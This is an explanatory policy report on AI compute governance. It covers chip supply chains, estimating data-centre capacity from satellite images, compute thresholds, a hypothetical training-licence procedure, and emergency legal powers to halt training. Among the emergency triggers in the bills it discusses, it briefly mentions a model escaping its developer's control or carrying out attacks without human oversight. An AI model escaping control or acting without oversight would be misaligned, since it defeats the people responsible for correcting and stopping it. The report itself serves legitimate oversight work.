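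Only ASML makes the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest chip circuits. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records 48 of them sold that year, up from 44 in 2024. The Dutch government can refuse an export license for any of these machines, and the US government has influence because they contain American parts. Sastry and colleagues note that other machines might produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

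Orders at these stages would take effect at very different speeds. A lab or data center owner can stop a training run the same day. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, those already installed would keep running, probably for several years, but growth in computing power would slow quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the end of 2025. Stopping ASML's deliveries would take the longest to have an effect, since chip factories could keep using the machines they have.

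The United States could therefore act alone against most of today's frontier training. To control the supply of new chips for longer, it would want Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cooperate.

### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

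- **Detectable:** a large training run needs thousands of chips, a big building, and a lot of power and cooling, all of which outsiders can notice.
- **Excludable:** whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A chip also has a limited capacity, so work for one user takes the place of work for another. Anyone can copy a published algorithm without taking it away from anybody else.
- **Quantifiable:** inspectors can count chips and look up each model's speed, memory and connections. From these they can calculate the largest run that a cluster could complete in a given time.
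- **Concentrated supply chain:** a few companies sell the chips and their essential parts, so a government can learn from them where new chips are going, or tell them to stop selling.

The paper rates compute high on all four properties. It does not rate data, algorithms or human talent high on any of them. It rates trained models high only on concentration, since few organizations can produce them, and low on detectability.

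These ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and quantifiability seems weaker in practice than in the list. Counting a cluster's chips shows its capacity, but someone inside would still have to report the size of any training run on it. Rated chip speeds can also be misleading. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than their specifications suggest, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's.

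Detectability depends heavily on size.

### How to find a large data center

A data center turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and most AI sites need large outdoor equipment, visible from above, to get rid of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database lists three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: rectangular cooling units topped with fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid.

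A search for a data center often starts with a news story or a company announcement. For example, Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found new buildings on a large area of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county. The buildings matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

The researchers then estimate how much computing hardware is inside. They count the cooling units and measure their fans to work out how much heat the site can remove, and so roughly how much power its hardware uses. They divide that by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server, to estimate the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gave almost exactly the same figure.

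In the United States, a data center's backup diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application may include the number of generators, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a site is running.

The method can produce large errors. At Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They now think about 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside. Even when a data center's size is clear, its user may be secret.

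Small sites pose a greater problem. Epoch AI generally includes American sites only if they are expected to reach about 100 megawatts when complete, and it warns that smaller ones are harder to find and could add up to a lot of compute. The 40-megawatt cluster in the example falls below that threshold. Sastry and colleagues add that someone could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated this with an AI supercomputer.

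A government could do better than outside researchers because it can demand records from power companies, builders and chip sellers, though only at home or in countries that cooperate. Elsewhere it would depend largely on satellites and spies.

### Where the concentration is weakening

More companies are designing their own AI chips. Google's chips, called TPUs, make up nearly 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents, and it has begun selling them to customers such as Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes Google's program as the most mature among the big cloud companies. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing a chip with Broadcom, an American company that helps customers turn their designs into finished products.

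This gives labs more choice of supplier but so far does little to weaken governments' control. The new designers are mostly American too, and they generally depend on TSMC and the same three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Advances in networking may weaken that control more. Broadcom now sells a chip meant to link more than a million processors across several data centers, which could reduce the need to train a model at a single large site.

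Chinese production is a more serious exception, since Beijing could keep its supply chain running after other governments had stopped theirs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and together they would match the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei also depends on foreign suppliers. Its leading chip in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Some of these parts came from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips avoid the shortage by using slower memory, which suits some kinds of inference better than training. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls prevent its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying ASML's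 most advanced machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030.

But 880,000 H100-equivalents is still about 30 times what the example run needs. Even if the chips ran at half their rated speed, one year's production would be enough for about fifteen such runs at once. Huawei's small share is a good reason to think China would struggle to match the American frontier, but it doesn't suggest that China couldn't train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

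Small owners pose a similar problem. The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% to 71%, which implies that small owners' share has been falling, but their number of chips has probably grown. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the total would have grown about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and the compute outside the five largest owners would have grown about sixfold, to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

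Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a "significant minority" of the world's AI compute to owners outside its main categories. Some of that compute belongs to well-known companies such as SpaceXAI and the cloud provider CoreWeave, and some to Chinese companies. Nvidia's four or five largest customers account for only about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership estimates.

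### Why the number of untracked chips matters

Barnett warns that a restriction could fail even if governments tracked a large majority of AI hardware, because the remaining chips could still be enough for a training run.

If governments had known the location of 99% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, the untracked 1% would have been about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for almost seven simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. To leave too little untracked compute for even one such run, they would have had to track more than 99.8%. If the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, an untracked 1% will grow at the same rate.

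This arithmetic exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the missing chips would probably belong to many owners. Several thousand universities and small companies with a few dozen chips each could not easily train a large model together without the fast connections of a single site. Someone would have to gather about 29,000 chips, connect them, and find 40 megawatts of power without attracting attention. A state could do this far more easily than a company. Barnett points out that states may already keep large numbers of AI chips in military data centers and refuse to include them in any tracking.

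How much a hidden cluster matters also depends on the restriction's purpose. If governments only want to slow the most capable models, they mainly need to control the largest sites, and someone with 29,000 hidden chips would be far behind. But if they want to keep everyone from developing a particular dangerous capability, a single hidden cluster could defeat the restriction, as long as 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to develop that capability.

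Barnett thinks it would be considerably easier for governments to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find chips already sold. Production is growing so fast that a registry of new chips could cover most of the world's AI compute within a year or so. But the older chips would still exist, and at the end of 2025 there were enough of them for almost 700 training runs of the example's size.

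## How would a compute threshold or a training license work?

A rule on AI training has to specify which training runs it covers. Most lawmakers have used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. A stricter rule would require a training license for every run above the threshold.

### Estimating the compute in a run

A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, using the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight (or parameter) per token. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, that gives

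6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is more than twice the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a quarter of California's, which is 10²⁶.

Someone outside the lab can check the figure against the hardware. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run needs about 694,000 chip-days, so 10,000 chips would take about 69 days. If the cloud company's records show that the lab used those chips for 140 days, the lab either ran them very inefficiently or did about twice the training it declared.

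Whether a model appears to cross a threshold can depend on how the terms in the formula are defined. If the example model had 2 trillion weights in total but only 200 billion active, someone who mistakenly used the total instead of the active number would get 2.4 × 10²⁶, which is above California's threshold.

Lawmakers also have to decide which computation counts. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, since a developer could otherwise stop pre-training just short of the threshold and do the rest of the training afterward. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also include compute used to generate synthetic training data. Distillation is harder to cover, because the developer's own training run can be small. An early version of New York's law had a separate category for distilled models, with a threshold of $5 million in compute costs, but legislators dropped that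 category.

### What the thresholds require

The table compares the main thresholds. Most of the details come from comparisons by two think tanks, CSIS (*Toward a Federal Framework*) and the Future of Privacy Forum (*Frontier AI Goes Federal*), and from the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Legal effect | Status in early December 2026 |
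|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Report training plans and safety test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, maintain security | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; large companies also publish a safety framework | In force |
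| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's | Signed December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar to California's, plus outside audits of large companies | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10²⁶ | Similar to the state laws, plus federally licensed auditors | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Safety framework and yearly audit for large companies; licensed outside assessors for the very largest | House bill, July 2026, since revised |
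| Anthropic's draft bill | 10²⁵ | Weaker duties than the FRONTIER Act's, according to critics | Leaked October 2026; Anthropic is revising it |

No rule in force forbids a training run, however large. A developer that crosses a threshold has to report, test or publish something, and can then train as large a model as it likes. California's SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

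But some of these laws already apply before a run is finished. California's statute, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer to include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the EU's threshold. A legislature that wanted to restrict training could keep these definitions and replace the reporting duty with a prohibition or a license requirement.

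A threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models than one of 10²⁶. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about eighteen above the European threshold of 10²⁵. The true numbers are probably higher, since labs rarely publish their training compute and have released more models since May. Reflection AI's Beam, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ for its pre-training, was below both thresholds, although the EU imposes lighter duties on documentation and copyright from 10²³.

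Regulators may also need to change a threshold as training methods improve. The EU can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, which brings the same duties as crossing the threshold. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could raise the American threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to change the law if smaller runs became dangerous.

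### A training license, step by step

None of the rules in the table requires a license to train, but OpenAI openly supported licenses for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require federal testing before release. The bill's text on Congress.wiki also calls for a plan that recommends licensing requirements.

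The procedure below is therefore hypothetical. It combines parts of several proposals with the way governments license other dangerous technologies. Suppose a lab needs a license for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. It wants to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

1. The lab applies before the run starts. It declares the planned compute, the site, the number of chips (say 100,000 H100s) and the expected length, about 87 days. It also explains how it will protect the weights and which dangerous abilities it will test for.
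2. The regulator checks that the figures agree, then refuses the license, grants it, or grants it with conditions such as better security. The data center's owner may not start the run until the lab has a license.
3. During the run, the owner reports how many chip-hours the lab has used. A quarter of the way through, after about 22 days, the total should be about 52 million. A much higher number would suggest a larger run than the lab declared.
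4. At agreed points, the lab gives evaluators a saved copy of the unfinished model. If they find a dangerous ability that the license doesn't allow, the lab has to stop until the regulator approves a new plan.
5. If the lab breaks the terms, the regulator can fine it, withdraw the license, and order the owner to disconnect the chips.

For the second step, the regulator needs to know which data centers to watch. A bill that Senator Mitt Romney introduced in December 2024 covers data centers built for frontier training that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second, according to ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 H100s. A site just below the limit could still finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, so a licensing law with the threshold in this example would have to cover smaller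 sites.

The regulator could begin the checks in the third step with the records of chip-hours, power and network use that cloud companies already keep for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such monitoring as ready to use, and cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested such software against a developer trying to fool it. Ansari also notes that the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

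Cloud records are less useful when a lab owns the computers it trains on, as Google does and as SpaceXAI does for much of its computing. The regulator would then need its own inspectors or meters. Chip-hours can also give a wrong estimate of how much computation a lab used. If a lab told the regulator to expect 30% of the chips' rated speed and then achieved 45%, it could fit a 50% larger run into the same number of hours. Meters built into the chips would count operations directly, but Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to spread them widely enough, so a licensing system introduced soon after a disaster would have to work without them.

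The fourth step is technically simple but depends on good tests and enough people to run them. Testing a saved copy lets the training run continue, which avoids the cost of idle chips. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million.

At the same price, the whole run would cost about $420 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly deter anyone from a project of that size. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July FRONTIER Act lists penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, which would be large enough to matter to a lab. Losing the license and access to the chips would still be a more serious threat.

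### Licensing release instead

Under a release license, a developer can train a model without permission but needs approval before offering it to others. China has a similar rule for public chatbots, which companies must register with the authorities after a security assessment.

The US government has recently acted in a similar way without a licensing law. In 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a report that the Trump administration approved a broad launch in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice law.

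Even a mandatory test before release may not let the government stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one proposal for this weakness. Under this proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each frontier model but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A training license could fail in the same way if the law treated a missed deadline as approval.

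A release license is easier for regulators because they can test the finished model. But by then the weights exist, and someone could steal them or the lab could use them internally. With a training license, regulators can act earlier but have to decide on less evidence. Virology regulators have the same difficulty, but an AI lab can save and test a model many times during training.

The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, could allow some limits on training. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models before labs used them, even internally. CAISI could also require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop a frontier model. Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could perhaps use this power to cap training runs. Most of the bill's measures, apart from its emergency powers, would not start for 18 months.

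### Is compute a good measure of risk?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute is the best first filter available, because it correlates with a model's capabilities, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. They accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk. They think crossing a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should help decide what the developer has to do next.

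The alternatives to compute are mostly unsuitable for a rule on training. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article, lists several, including benchmark scores, revenue, number of users, and number of parameters. Nobody can measure a model's benchmark scores or count its users before it is trained. The number of parameters is known in advance, but it leaves out how much data the model learns from.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, is much more critical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the formula above, the Meta model took about a fifth of the compute. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that small specialized models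 might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

Defenders of a compute threshold can reply that Hooker's example compares models from different years, and that among models of the same age, more compute still usually means more capability. They can also argue that the threshold doesn't have to be exact, since testing can clear a harmless model that crosses it. But a dangerous model below the threshold wouldn't be tested.

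These errors matter more when the threshold is a cap, which prohibits larger training runs. A reporting rule that catches a harmless model gives the developer some unnecessary paperwork, but a cap that catches one stops a useful project. Heim and Koessler's case for using a threshold as a filter is therefore not enough to justify a cap. A cap could still slow the development of the most capable models, which tend to need the largest runs. But Hooker's objection is very hard to answer if the cap is meant to prevent one particular dangerous ability.

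*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) raises a newer criticism, that the EU, US and UK thresholds all ignore inference. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, or if it tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴, though these figures are illustrative, not measured. The paper concludes that thresholds are useful for picking out models to examine but cannot be the whole of regulation.

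Inference also costs money and needs chips, so serving millions of customers with a smaller model that needs a hundred attempts at each question would be very expensive. That expense might do less to prevent a disaster, because someone planning an attack may need only a few good answers and could afford thousands of attempts.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual training runs. They suggest identifying these companies by measures such as annual spending on AI research and development. A company's security, internal use of models and research practices can all create risk, and none of these depends on the size of a single training run. Research and development spending also still appears in a company's accounts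 if the company moves compute from training to inference.

The July FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. A developer that crosses 10²⁶ FLOP counts as large if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For the very largest developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill adds together the figures for affiliated companies, so a lab could not avoid the thresholds by splitting itself up.

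Company-based rules would suit a short halt, because the government could name the few labs that had to stop. They would work less well for a lasting cap, because a new company, or a foreign lab with no business in the country, might train a dangerous model before its revenue or spending was high enough for the rules to cover it. For a lasting cap, a government would still need a limit on individual training runs that applied to everyone.

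### Would a low threshold catch startups?

David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in Anthropic's draft bill. In an October 2026 post included in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the bill to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he added that leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold, and that large labs could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

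Only about eighteen known models are that large, which suggests that few startups train them today. But Sacks is right that more startups could. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and the price should fall as chips improve. Startups that fine-tune another company's model could also reach the threshold if the law adds the original training compute to their own. The European Commission's guidelines reduce this problem by generally treating such a company as the provider of a new model only if its fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original compute.

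Safety advocates criticized the same bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A low threshold can therefore come with light duties, so the costs Sacks complained about depend on the duties as well as the threshold.

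Lawmakers can answer much of his objection by exempting small companies. California, for example, limits some duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This works for publishing and auditing requirements, where the main complaint is the cost of compliance. But the same exemption would be a loophole in a ban on dangerous training runs, because a company's low revenue doesn't make its model safer.

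## What legal powers could halt a training run in an emergency?

No American statute in force in December 2026 expressly lets an official stop an AI training run. To stop one after a disaster, a president would have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for sanctions, military production or exports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviews these laws and concludes that a robust system of oversight would almost certainly need new legislation. Several bills would grant clearer authority.

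### Existing American statutes

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense and make companies put defense orders ahead of other work. The Act's definition of national defense, quoted by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness, so the response to an AI disaster could plausibly qualify. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 order to make labs report on their training.

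The Defense Production Act's allocation power is probably the closest thing to an existing power over training. The president might direct a cloud company to give its chips to defense work, which would leave none for the lab that was using them. In 1942 the War Production Board used a similar wartime power to close nonessential gold mines and free their miners and machinery for the war effort. But nobody has used the Act to stop an AI company's computing, and Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that Congress designed the Act's powers of compulsion for heavy industry and that they fit AI awkwardly. The Act is also temporary. When Lawfare was writing, Congress had extended it only through September 2026, so a president acting in December would need a later renewal.

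The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) works faster. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the government can block transactions involving foreign property the same day, without first holding a hearing. The government could use this power to stop a foreign company from renting American chips to train a model. The law would be much harder to use against an American lab training in an American data center, because a substantial part of the threat must come from outside the country. Government lawyers might try to meet that requirement by pointing to the lab's foreign investors, or to foreign spies who could steal the model's weights.

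Courts have also limited the use of IEEPA. The Act exempts informational materials, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs. A lab would surely cite these rulings.

The Commerce Department can impose export controls without a declaration of emergency, and it can require a license for a particular item with immediate effect. In June 2026 it used these controls against two finished models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Paul, Weiss later warned that orders issued after a model's release will not always work, particularly for open models, which is one reason to want a power that applies before release.

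Export law could affect training indirectly. It treats sharing controlled technology with most foreign nationals as an export, even inside the United States, so the Commerce Department could bar a lab's foreign researchers from working on an unfinished model. That might badly slow a lab with many foreign staff, but a team of Americans could legally continue. Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review, though a lab could still argue that an order was unconstitutional.

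The Institute for Law & AI also lists two slower tools: conditions on federal funding and the consumer protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Frontier labs depend little on federal money. The FTC has made companies delete models, as in its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, but it first has to show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly.

### Injunctions and state laws

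A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days. After hearing both sides, the judge can issue a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial. Either order could cover training, internal use or release, and the lab could appeal the injunction. But somebody has to bring a legal claim and show that they will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. The victims of an AI disaster could easily prove harm from the model that caused it, but would find it much harder to prove that a different, half-trained model was about to injure them.

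In May 1984 Judge John Sirica issued an injunction blocking a University of California field test of bacteria engineered to protect crops from frost. The plaintiffs won because NIH, a federal agency, had approved the test without the adequate environmental review that the law required. The test went ahead in 1987. AI training needs no federal approval, so a plaintiff has no similar decision to challenge. A data center running generators without the right permit might be easier to stop.

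State frontier AI laws mostly require developers to give officials information. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, lists California, New York and now Illinois as having enacted such laws. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can sue for penalties, but the law gives no official the power to order a halt.

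In November 2026 California released recommendations for stronger rules, including emergency shutdowns. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that these recommendations, like the federal proposals, assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it. They don't make clear what evidence would be enough, and the shutdown procedure may be untested.

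A governor might be able to halt a training run without an AI law. In 2020, governors used general emergency and public health powers to close thousands of businesses within days of the first COVID-19 outbreaks. Depending on state law, a similar order might close a data center, but the lab could move the run to another state.

### The EU AI Act

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, so the procedure seems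 better suited to a long dispute than to an emergency.

The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act mainly concern models on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it largely leaves out purely internal use. A developer has to tell the Commission about a very large training run, but the Commission has no clear power to stop one, even inside the EU. Its influence comes from the threat to European sales, which could matter a great deal to a lab that planned to sell the model there.

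### The voluntary accord and other informal pressure

The White House has so far relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a review in which labs give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The order expressly does not create a mandatory license for developing or releasing models. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

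On September 29, leading AI companies signed the White House accord, a further set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor might find a reason to stop a training run, but the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop it.

Still, a company may find a presidential request hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June export controls were an implicit threat to every other lab. OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later. If a lab feared the consequences of refusing, a phone call might therefore stop a training run sooner than any statute could, but there would be no public order to review.

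### Bills with emergency powers

The most detailed emergency power is in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the version of July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a lab's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." In the summary from Lori Trahan's office, this means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three dangers:

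- help, not otherwise publicly available, with a cyber weapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one
- a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- escape from the control of the model's developer or user.

A provisional order takes effect as soon as the secretary serves it on a lab, and the secretary can skip the warning if the danger is too close to allow one. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request, so by day 40 at the latest. The provisional order expires on day 45 unless the secretary has issued a final order, which lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

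The lab cannot challenge the provisional order in court until there is a final order, except by arguing that the law itself is unconstitutional. Even then, the halt continues unless a judge suspends it. The secretary has to send each order to Congress within three days and publish the final ones, with redactions where necessary.

Leaving 100,000 chips idle for 45 days would cost $216 million at $2 per chip-hour, though the lab could use them for other work. The maximum daily fine for defying an order is about twice the daily cost of leaving the chips idle. Anyone who willfully defies the order could also go to prison for up to ten years. The order binds companies that knowingly take part in the forbidden work, which would presumably include a cloud company that kept the run going. It also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs.

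This power would work well against one dangerous model, but after a disaster a government might want to stop every large training run. Each order would have to name a developer and its models and describe the source of the danger. Commerce might have strong evidence about the finished model that caused the disaster but almost none about its half-trained successor, let alone a rival lab's next model. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would replace several uncertain powers with a clear but narrow one.

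Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Hashim and colleagues, the new version still lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have overridden some of them.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it became law. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a targeted power, with due process, to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." That wording suggests orders against particular models rather than a general halt.

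The SAFE AI Act's slower powers might do more to limit training. CAISI could limit development inputs or the growth of capabilities, or require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think it could use the oversight requirement to ban fully automated AI research. But these powers would not start for 18 months, and if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would be about 11 times as large by then.

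Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval, based on tests by independent organizations, before releasing an advanced model. The requirement applies to release, so a lab could presumably finish training a model before getting approval.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, such as a loss of control. Companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order and up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, which would largely determine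 whether it applied to an unfinished model. A shutdown might also stop copies of a model from running without preventing its developer from training a replacement.

### Anthropic's draft and its critics

The trigger in Anthropic's leaked draft bill is similar to the one in the July FRONTIER Act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay these evaluators, as long as the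 payment didn't depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico, which published the leaked draft, that these were sensible policies the company had been urging on lawmakers since June.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. These criticisms are not a good reason to prefer the July FRONTIER Act, which uses almost the same numbers. Any emergency power needs some trigger, and a lower one would let the government stop more models for smaller dangers.

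A more serious weakness is that the draft, according to Bot Mutiny, covers release and use but not training, while the July FRONTIER Act explicitly covers development. Hashim also objects that the draft might weaken the government's existing power to block a release. Anthropic's promised revision could change the draft on either point.

### Moratoriums on data centers

Local governments can already block the construction of new data centers. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025, and Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium. Officials usually adopt these measures over concerns about electricity, water and land. Developers can challenge them in court, as they can other planning decisions.

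A construction moratorium would not stop a training run at a site already operating. As the Colossus 2 example showed, one of today's largest sites could in theory finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. Owners could also replace old chips with more efficient ones in the same building, and the moratorium would not limit how labs used them. A national moratorium would slow the growth of both training and inference, with more effect after a year or two, when the blocked sites would otherwise have opened.

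### Legal objections to a halt

The most likely challenge to a halt under an existing statute is that Congress never authorized it. American courts increasingly expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance, and stopping frontier training would surely count as one. A new law could answer this objection, but constitutional objections would remain.

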